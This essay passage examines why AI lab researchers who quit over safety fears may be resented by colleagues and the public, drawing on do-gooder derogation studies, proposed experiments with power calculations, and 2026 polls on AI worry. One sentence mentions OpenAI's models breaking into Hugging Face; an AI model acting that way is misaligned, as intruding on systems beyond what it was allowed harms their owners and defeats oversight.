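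If opinions follow a bell curve, a split of 71 to 29 corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 1.1, more than twice the 0.48 from Holubar's replication. Neither question was about a colleague who had refused to do something, so a gap this large can arise without anyone feeling judged.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could address much of this by varying whether and why a researcher leaves. AI researchers and comparable outsiders, such as engineers of similar age and pay at companies that don't build frontier models, would each read one version of a story about an invented researcher. In every version she has trained models at a leading lab for three years and is good at her job. In the first she resigns because she thinks the work is too dangerous and that it is wrong to continue. In the second she resigns to live near her parents, and in the third she stays.

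Both leavers should give up the same amount of stock, and both should finish their projects before leaving so that nobody can resent being left with extra work. Unlike Coxon, the moral leaver shouldn't appeal to other employees, so that any reproach is only imagined.

As in the 2008 experiments, participants would rate how much they like her, respect her and want to work with her. They would also rate how sincere and how naive she is, to detect suspicion and trivialization. They would then rate their own morality and guess how she would rate it. The gap between these two ratings measures expected reproach. Finally, they would estimate the risk from AI and say whether resigning reduces it.

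Moral threat is the best explanation if researchers put down only the moral leaver, outsiders don't put her down, and the researchers who expect the most reproach are the harshest. The case for it is stronger if the pattern holds among people who agree about the risk. If researchers put down both leavers equally, they probably care about loyalty. If researchers and outsiders who think the risk is small are equally hard on the moral leaver, they probably just disagree with her.

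Some ambiguity would remain because nobody can randomly assign people to spend three years at OpenAI, and participants who dislike the leaver may assume she would dislike them. The experimenters could ask a random half of participants about reproach first, as Minson and Monin did with vegetarians. But the effect in that study was only about 0.3, and detecting one that small would require about 175 researchers in each half who had read about the moral leaver.

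### How many people would it need?

The simplest test has researchers and outsiders each rate either the moral leaver or the stayer, which makes four groups. If the gap between leaver and stayer ratings differs by D standard deviations between researchers and outsiders, 80 percent power requires n ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / D² people per group. If researchers rate the leaver 0.48 standard deviations below the stayer and outsiders rate them equally, n is about 136, the same as for actors and observers. If outsiders instead rate the leaver 0.5 above the stayer, D rises to 0.98 and n falls to about 33.

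| Researchers rate the leaver lower by | Outsiders rate the leaver higher by | People per group | AI researchers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.48 | 0 | 136 | 272 |
| 0.48 | 0.25 | 59 | 118 |
| 0.48 | 0.50 | 33 | 66 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 348 | 696 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 49 | 98 |

Planning for 33 would be risky. If outsiders were indifferent, the power would be only about 28 percent, and if they admired the leaver, the test could succeed even though researchers had nothing against her. To show that researchers put her down, the experimenters would also have to compare the two groups of researchers directly, which takes about 70 in each if the effect is 0.48.

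The experiment doesn't need as many researchers as outsiders. Outsiders are much easier to find, and with 500 of them in each group, it would need only about 79 researchers per group instead of 136, even if outsiders were indifferent. That is also enough for the direct comparison. Adding a third condition, in which the researcher leaves for a personal reason, brings the total to 237 researchers and 1,500 outsiders.

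### Would AI researchers take part, and tell the truth?

Finding 237 of them would be difficult. The 482 Facebook employees who answered Blind's poll were about 0.8 percent of the company's staff. At that rate, the experimenters would have to reach about 30,000 AI researchers, almost certainly more than the frontier labs employ. The response to the July letter on pacing suggests that personal invitations should do better, but recruiting mostly from the letter's signers would exclude most of the people who see no problem with the work. AIWI would have a similar problem, because employees who trust a whistleblower charity probably think better of people who leave than their colleagues do.

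Participants might not be candid, since employees have reasons to hide both admiration and resentment. Showing each participant only one version of the story would help, because they couldn't tell that the experiment was about the reason for leaving. Asking about an invented researcher would also be less sensitive than asking about Coxon, though people may react more mildly to somebody who doesn't exist.

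AI employees have grounds for caution. OpenAI has dropped its old exit agreements, but according to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws that contain whistleblower protections. The experimenters would still need to check that participants work at a lab. AIWI's survey includes trivial questions that only insiders could answer, which seems sensible. But security-minded researchers would notice that AIWI promises to collect no metadata (data about how and when someone responds) and then says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey.

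Removing names wouldn't be enough to keep answers anonymous at companies this small. Suppose a pretraining team has 40 members, and the survey asks for gender, one of four age bands and one of three lengths of service. That makes 24 combinations, with fewer than two people in each on average, so a manager with the data could often work out who said what. The experimenters should ask only for a broad job category and pool the results across companies. They then couldn't test whether Anthropic's staff, who supposedly understand the danger better, resent a leaver more than OpenAI's do.

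## Does the resentment spread to the wider public?

The resentment probably doesn't spread much, at least not for the reason Monin gives. Most people have done nothing that a researcher would condemn by resigning, so few are likely to feel judged. Commentators may still lead people to distrust the researcher, but no pollster appears to have published figures on how many people distrust Jacob Coxon.

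In do-gooder derogation, people who feel judged put the leaver down for having acted morally. People who distrust Coxon because they heard he was a plant aren't doing this, even if their insults sound the same, because they don't believe he acted morally in the first place. If hostility comes from feeling judged, heavy users of AI should be the harshest critics, however little news they follow. If it comes from commentary, it should depend on what people read and how they vote, and someone who has never used a chatbot could be as hostile as anyone.

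### Do people feel guilty about using AI?

Observers in the moral rebel experiments did not dislike the rebel. Most of the public are also observers, but many of them use AI. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 51 percent of Americans said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* also reports that 27 percent had never used AI and 55 percent expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

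If 73 percent had used AI and 55 percent expected net harm, at least 28 percent must fall into both groups (73 + 55 − 100). These people have the most reason to feel uncomfortable when a researcher quits. But the question was about harm in their own lives, and someone can think her phone does her more harm than good without believing it is wrong to own one. The share who see using AI as a moral failing is probably well below 28 percent, though these polls didn't measure this.

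Coxon also gave users little reason to feel accused, because he blamed the companies and appealed to other lab researchers. A vegetarian at dinner rejects what everyone else is eating, but Coxon's thread was about building AI, not using it. People have slightly more reason to feel accused as shareholders, since anyone with a pension in a broad index fund probably owns a little of Nvidia and Microsoft. Few of them think of themselves as AI investors, though, and those who do may worry more about losing money than about whether the investment is wrong.

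### The neighbour who never flies

Climate campaigners are a useful comparison because nearly everyone in their audience burns fossil fuels. Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, tested whether people resent a campaigner who lives an exceptionally green life. They surveyed 2,204 American adults online, after excluding 158 people who probably lived abroad.

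Each participant read one of six stories about Katherine Branner, who encourages people to look into a renewable electricity plan that costs about 10 percent more. She is either a leading scientist giving a public talk or a neighbour. In the greenest version, she never flies, eats no meat or cheese, and has one of the most efficient homes in the country. In the middle version, she has signed up for the plan, eats less meat than she used to and avoids flying when she can. In the least green version, she eats a lot of meat, wastes energy and hasn't got round to signing up.

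Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to look into the plan. They then answered questions about Branner's credibility, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from −1 to +1.

| | Least green | Middle | Greenest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interest in the plan, scientist | 2.57 | 3.08 | 2.97 |
| Interest in the plan, neighbour | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.95 |
| Credibility, scientist | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
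| Credibility, neighbour | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Participants found the greenest version of Branner about as credible as the middle version. She was slightly less persuasive, averaging 2.96 against 3.06 across both roles, but the difference was not significant (d = −0.09, p = .09). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a penalty of 0.23 points to an advantage of 0.02. A penalty of 0.23 would be about a fifth of a standard deviation, less than half the effect in Holubar's replication of the moral rebel study.

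Even if the penalty is real, participants may not have resented Branner. They may have thought they could never live like her, as Sparkman and Attari also suggest. The researchers didn't ask whether participants liked her or felt judged by her. They expected a larger penalty for the neighbour than for the scientist, because people compare themselves more with those close to them, but interest fell by 0.10 for the neighbour and 0.11 for the scientist.

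The result may understate the problem for AI researchers. Sparkman and Attari point out that some participants may not have known that diet and flying matter for the climate, in which case they had no reason to feel outdone. They think derogation could be stronger where people already care about the issue. Participants also only imagined meeting Branner, and might find a real neighbour who never flies more irritating.

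Hypocrisy affected credibility far more than excessive virtue did. The scientist who ignored her own advice lost 0.38 points of credibility compared with the middle version (d ≈ 1.07). This suggests the public would, if anything, be harder on Evan Hubinger, who shares Coxon's fear and still works at Anthropic, than on Coxon, who left. Zeteo's writers reacted this way to the employees who backed Coxon.

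### Attacks on the messenger

People who feel no guilt can still lose trust in someone who is personally attacked. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) reports two large online surveys in which participants read one of 18 descriptions of a climate scientist. Allegations that the scientist had a large carbon footprint greatly reduced the scientist's credibility and made participants less inclined to follow the advice to save energy.

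Coxon's OpenAI equity is his closest equivalent to a climate advocate's large carbon footprint, because critics can say that he profits from what he condemns. The claims about donors and publicists suggest instead that someone else is behind his warning, and they might do more or less damage than a charge of hypocrisy.

A charge of hypocrisy is also easier to answer. Sparkman and Attari cite research in which climate advocates regained credibility by saying they had cut a previously large carbon footprint. The audience apparently judged them on how they lived now. This is encouraging for leavers criticized for helping to build the technology, since resigning is a similar reform. But the finding offers little help against a claim of secret backing, because Coxon could prove that he had sold his OpenAI shares but has no document that could prove nobody helped him.

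The effect of such claims probably also depends on whose side people think he is on. Americans already distrust AI companies. In a Verasight poll conducted before the resignation, 9 percent thought the companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43 percent thought they were mainly designed to benefit the companies. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that 15 percent of respondents to a survey by Anthropic trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, and 43 percent trusted independent experts.

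Public distrust of AI companies helps Coxon if people see him as an independent expert who has broken with the companies, but hurts him if critics persuade people that his warning is marketing or that Anthropic's investors are behind it. Tying him to the AI industry may therefore do him more harm with the general public than tying him to effective altruism, which many people have never heard of.

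### What do 173 million views mean?

By 25 September, Coxon's thread had 173 million views, according to Johnston. Judging by earlier counts, about two thirds of those views had come by 9 September and almost nine tenths by the 10th, so many viewers would have read his words before they heard much from his critics.

Critics responded quickly. On 10 September, Bolt (2026) told readers of the conservative site Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that the story had become "a lot more complicated". The thread gained only about 4 million views between 13 and 25 September, while the attacks continued for weeks. People who first heard of Coxon late in the month may have seen the accusations before the thread.

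Views measure attention rather than approval, because a view can come from a supporter, somebody who scrolls past, or an opponent who returns to argue. Likes are a better measure of approval, but X doesn't publish a count of dislikes, so a post that divides its audience evenly can look as popular as one that nearly everybody admires.

Anecdotes suggest that some people outside technology took him seriously. Forlini reports that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to do the same. A friend of Forlini's who covers arts and culture asked her in a group chat what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse". But people can be frightened by a warning without having any opinion of the person who gave it.

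### Did the public start to care more about AI?

According to Johnston, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, found that AI gained more importance to the public in one week after the resignation than in the previous year. In March, the firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) had ranked AI only 30th of 40 issues, although it was already rising faster than any other. The firm used maxdiff, in which respondents repeatedly pick the most important issue from short lists.

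Critics have accused the firm of bias. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called one of the firm's earlier AI reports a Democratic messaging document because the report tested which arguments increase support for Democrats. This is a good reason to be wary of results that depend on how the firm words an argument, but a weaker reason to doubt a rise over time, because a constant slant can't produce a rise.

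But AI still didn't become a leading issue for voters. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 voters in May and June. Of these, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when a New York Times/Siena poll in October let voters name any issue as the most important in deciding their vote, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres.

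### How worried were people that autumn?

Most Americans were worried about AI. In mid-September, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) attributes a similar finding to Politico, and both articles probably describe the same poll. On 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In early October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who thought so at 64 percent, based on a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research.

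These figures don't show that fear more than doubled from the 27 percent in the spring, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. Where Quinnipiac repeated a question, opinion had barely moved. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September. That share had risen from 44 to 55 percent in the year before March, well before Coxon resigned.

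The public's main worry also differed somewhat from Coxon's. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. In an earlier Anthropic survey, from late 2025, Americans likewise mentioned crime, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

Most people also wanted a milder remedy than the temporary ban that Coxon had raised as a possibility. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent of respondents said American companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped.

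None of these polls measures trust in Coxon, and worry about AI can rise while trust in him falls. Suppose his thread makes 20 out of every 100 people start worrying, and critics later convince ten of those 20 that he was a plant. Those ten may well keep worrying if they have also heard Dario Amodei give a similar warning or read about OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. A poll about AI would then show a 20-point rise in worry, even though half of the people Coxon persuaded no longer trusted him.

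Rising worry isn't good evidence that he caused it either, since the attack on Hugging Face, his resignation and Amodei's essay all came within two months. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This suggests that many were ready to believe someone who condemned those leaders, but it doesn't show whether they believed him in particular.

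### Republicans and Democrats

If the hostile commentary influenced the public, it should have influenced Republicans most, because much of it came from conservatives and linked Coxon to Democrats. There are no figures on opinion of him by party, but several polls from 2026 asked Republicans and Democrats about AI.

In July, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether AI is risky for society and counted everyone who found it at least somewhat risky. On 15 and 16 September, shortly after President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, the survey *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters whether they put safety or innovation first. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the share who answered "very serious" when asked a few days later how serious the risks are.

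| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is at least somewhat risky (July) | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| Safety comes before innovation (mid-September) | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| AI's risks are very serious (late September) | 53% | 45% | 29% |

The questions differ too much to show that the parties split after the resignation, though it looks that way. Nearly everyone can agree that AI is somewhat risky, so the July question would have hidden any difference in how strongly people felt. The split may also be older than the resignation. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 percent three years later. The gap opened because liberals became more worried while conservatives' concern barely changed.

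The mid-September result suggests that the backlash hadn't turned Republicans against AI safety, since 73 percent of them still put it before innovation. They could also have believed that Coxon was part of a Democratic operation. In that case, the critics would have damaged him without doing much to help the companies that want less regulation.

A pollster could test this cheaply by describing Coxon's resignation to all respondents and mentioning the scholarship and the publicist to only half of them. If roughly half of people trusted him to begin with, a poll of 1,000 respondents would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in trust of about 9 percentage points. It would be much worse at comparing the parties. Even with 500 Republicans and 500 Democrats, the fall would have to be about 18 points larger in one party than in the other for the poll to have the same chance of detecting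 the difference.

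## What can a leaver do to provoke less resentment?

A leaver can probably reduce the resentment a little by making clear that she doesn't look down on the people who stay. No published experiment seems to have tested this with resignation statements, so any advice has to come from studies of shoppers, doctors and vegans. Wording that spares colleagues' feelings also tends to weaken the warning, and a leaver may reasonably decide the warning matters more.

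### Moral reasons and personal ones

*When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* (Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen, 2018) tested how much a person's stated reason matters. Its online survey described a new kind of grocery shop that uses no packaging, so customers bring their own containers. The survey asked only half the participants to sign a petition for more of these shops. Signing was deliberately tedious, and 84 percent of those asked declined.

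Everyone then read a Facebook post by an invented student who had signed. In one version he signed for the environment, and in the other to save money. Participants rated his character and how much they liked and respected him. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale for the 214 people in the analysis.

| | Signed for the environment | Signed to save money |
| --- | --- | --- |
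| Participants who had declined to sign | 4.41 | 5.08 |
| Participants who were never asked | 5.65 | 4.98 |

Giving a moral reason lowered the student's rating by 0.67 points among people who had declined (d = 0.59) and raised it by 0.67 points among people who had never faced the choice (d = 0.76). This supports the claim that people who went along judge a do-gooder differently from people who didn't. The researchers had no part in the 2008 experiments and used a larger sample than any of those experiments did.

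The study has two weaknesses. Bolderdijk and colleagues asked one group to sign and excluded the 19 people who agreed, but they couldn't exclude the people in the other group who would have agreed. Those 19 would probably have liked the environmentalist most. The researchers also told the people who declined that the student, unlike them, had chosen to sign, which comes close to an open reproach.

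If Dana hides her fears and tells everyone at the lab that she is leaving to live nearer her parents, Tom has little reason to feel judged. Some do-gooders do this. Leiden Psychology Blog's *When doing the right thing is... annoying* gives the example of vegetarians who say they just don't like the taste of meat. But Dana would be lying, and nobody would hear her warning.

If a leaver gives her real reason on X, far more strangers than colleagues will see it, and most of those strangers have never had to decide whether to work at an AI lab. On these results, a moral reason should earn her more goodwill overall, even if she loses some inside the company.

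### Telling people that you don't judge them

Lauren Howe and Benoît Monin (2017) studied doctors who advertise their own fitness, looking for wording that would let people set a good example without putting others off. *It can backfire when doctors make a show of their own healthy living* (Fradera, 2017) describes one of their experiments, in which 143 overweight people with concerns about their weight rated ten doctors' profiles, five of which emphasised the doctor's fitness. The participants expected those five doctors to be more judgemental and were less willing to choose them. Duan (2017) reports that people who weren't overweight didn't react this way.

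Howe and Monin then tried two changes to the fit doctors' profiles. In the first, the doctors admitted they found it hard to make time for exercise. Participants thought these doctors were somewhat less judgemental, but were still reluctant to choose them. In the second, the doctors added that everyone has their own definition of a healthy life. Participants now preferred the fit doctors to the others.

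A reassuring sentence can help only if people dislike do-gooders because they expect to be judged. Bolderdijk and colleagues doubt this explanation. In their study, people who had declined to sign were less satisfied with themselves after reading the environmentalist's post than the money-saver's (4.92 versus 5.55 out of 7). They argue that a stranger's post was unlikely to make anyone fear disapproval, so it must have reminded participants of their own failings. If they are right, Tom will feel bad even if Dana writes kindly.

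That argument is weak, because people can easily imagine a stranger's disapproval, as the meat-eaters in Minson and Monin's studies did without meeting a vegetarian. Both causes probably contribute, in which case a reassuring sentence would remove only some of the resentment.

The comparison with doctors is also loose. Patients can avoid a doctor without thinking less of her. A doctor can also sincerely say that there are many ways to be healthy, but a researcher who thinks her former team might get everyone killed can't sincerely say that everyone has their own definition of safety. She can still criticize the work without criticizing the people who do it. Provided she means it, Dana could write, "I think this project should stop. I also know people here who have thought about it as hard as I have and decided to stay, and I don't think less of them."

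### Admitting one's own part

The evidence is mixed on whether admitting a fault helps. Admitting to a struggle with exercise did little for the fit doctors, but in the dissertation *The anticipation of devaluation* (Howe, 2017), overweight participants felt more comfortable discussing their health with a doctor who smoked or was overweight than with a healthy one. In a further study, overweight participants saw a picture of a doctor's home office with signs of fast food, signs of smoking, or neither. Only the signs of fast food made them more comfortable with the doctor. A fault may help most when it resembles the listener's own.

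That may not carry over to leavers. Someone who trained models for three years has done what the stayers are doing, but she has since stopped, while these doctors still had their bad habits. She is more like a doctor who has quit smoking, and a patient who still smokes may not find that comforting. "I did this too" can easily sound like "I used to be as bad as you." A leaver has other reasons to admit her part, such as answering people who accuse her of complicity, but we can't assume that her colleagues will like her better for it.

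A leaver can do little to bring about self-affirmation, which seemed to remove the dislike in the last of the 2008 experiments. Listeners have to think about their own good qualities before they learn of the refusal, and Dana can't set her colleagues that exercise before she resigns. She could praise them in her farewell message, but praise from the person whose decision hurt them may seem patronising.

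### Duties, consequences and blunt words

A researcher who leaves a lab for moral reasons can appeal to duty, by saying that building this technology is wrong, or to consequences, by saying that she expects to reduce the danger more by working elsewhere. *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* (Judge, Fernando and Tan, 2019) compared these two kinds of reason by varying why a vegan had given up animal products. Participants expected more reproach from the vegan who gave duty-based reasons, and rated that vegan less favorably.

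This makes sense because a duty usually applies to everyone in the same position. If it is wrong for Dana to train these models, it is presumably wrong for Tom too. But her belief that she could do more good elsewhere may depend on her own skills, so he can agree with her and stay. Still, Judge and colleagues' result deserves less weight than the other experiments here, because it comes from a conference poster whose abstract gives no sample size or averages.

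If Dana argues from consequences, she is also likely to hear the reply, familiar from Chung's survey, that her leaving will achieve nothing. She might therefore face less dislike but more argument, which is probably worthwhile if she has an answer.

A leaver's choice of words may matter as much as her reasons. *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation* (Leach and Dhont, 2023) reports three studies with 1,409 British adults. In one, 343 meat-eaters read short online exchanges about farm animals. They were less interested in getting to know someone who said "murder" and "flesh" than someone who used the usual euphemisms (d = 0.56). Treating an animal as an individual, by calling it "she" or "someone", made no difference, so the meat-eaters apparently minded only the words that named the harm.

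In the largest study, the speaker used all of these kinds of language together. Meat-eaters rated his arrogance at 4.28 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.77 for a speaker who used conventional language. Vegans also thought he sounded more arrogant, though they still wanted to get to know him. Since vegans had no meat-eating to feel guilty about, some of the reaction was probably to his tone.

The 106 vegetarians who still ate eggs or dairy reacted much as the meat-eaters did. Their average interest in meeting him was 3.12, compared with 4.03 for the conventional speaker. Lab employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing and kept working are in a similar halfway position. If the comparison holds, their partial agreement won't necessarily make them more tolerant of a leaver who talks about killing everyone.

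### How Sharma and Coxon put it

Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic seven months apart in 2026 and made very different statements. Sharma wrote a letter to his colleagues and then posted it on X. According to NE Herald's *"World in peril"* (2026), he said it had become clear to him that it was time to move on. He warned of danger from AI but also from "a whole series of interconnected crises", and referred to the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford. He gave a personal reason for leaving, and the danger he described was too broad to single out anyone's job.

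Coxon's opening post, reproduced in Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* (2026), is much more direct. He mentioned his three years of pretraining research as experience rather than as a confession. In the next lines, "they" are racing and "our lives" are at stake, so he placed himself among the people in danger rather than those causing it. His reasons were about consequences, but these were consequences for everyone, which left a colleague little room to call the choice personal.

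He partly blamed the situation. Stanciuc notes his argument that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems, and he also blamed competition between them. But he also blamed people's choices. According to Harici, he said Anthropic had joined the race out of an ambition to be first, and he appealed directly to the staff who remained.

The experiments suggest that Coxon's statement should have annoyed colleagues more than Sharma's. But several colleagues publicly endorsed Coxon, while almost none responded publicly to Sharma. Two cases can't show what caused this difference, because the statements also differed in audience and timing.

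Researchers could test whether wording matters by randomly assigning lab employees to read different versions of the same resignation statement. If wording had as large an effect as the student's reason had on people who hadn't signed the petition (d = 0.59), the study would need about 46 employees per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

### What softening costs

The gentlest explanation Dana could give is that nobody at the company is to blame because the race leaves everyone no choice. Tom would probably welcome this, since it is the reason he gives himself for staying. But if Dana is leaving because she rejects that reason, she would be endorsing an argument she doesn't believe. She can instead say that competition makes it hard to stop, but that people are still choosing to continue.

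When everyone softens their reasons, a group can also misjudge what its members think. A researcher argues in a University of Groningen article (2018) that people avoid talking about flying less because it causes friction. Everyone then sees only other people flying, assumes they are comfortable with it, and flies too. Suppose ten researchers leave a lab in a year, six of them out of fear, and all ten say they are ready for a new challenge. The people who stay will see ten ordinary departures, and those who are privately worried may each think they are the only one.

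Blunt words are also clearer. The language that most put off Leach and Dhont's meat-eaters also made the speaker's position clearest to them (d = 0.93 for how likely they thought he was to be vegetarian or vegan). Sharma's readers had to guess why he left, and many commentators guessed that compromises on safety had driven him out.

It isn't certain that a resented leaver persuades fewer people. Bolderdijk and colleagues asked participants how much they liked the idea of the packaging-free shop. Those who had declined to sign liked it somewhat less after reading the environmentalist's post than after the money-saver's (4.40 against 4.91), but the difference wasn't significant. Bolderdijk and colleagues also describe experiments by Zane and colleagues on ethical shopping, in which people who had put down shoppers more ethical than themselves were afterwards less angry at unethical companies.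 Minson and Monin found hints of the opposite in their results on support for eating meat.

Some leavers want their colleagues to feel reproached. If Dana believes Tom is helping to endanger everyone alive, she may think he ought to be uncomfortable, and a message that leaves him at ease wouldn't do what she wants. Bolderdijk and colleagues suggest that people might dismiss a do-gooder at first and follow the example later, but their survey couldn't test this because it measured reactions immediately. An employee with a mortgage and unvested stock could easily take a year to decide that a colleague who left was right.
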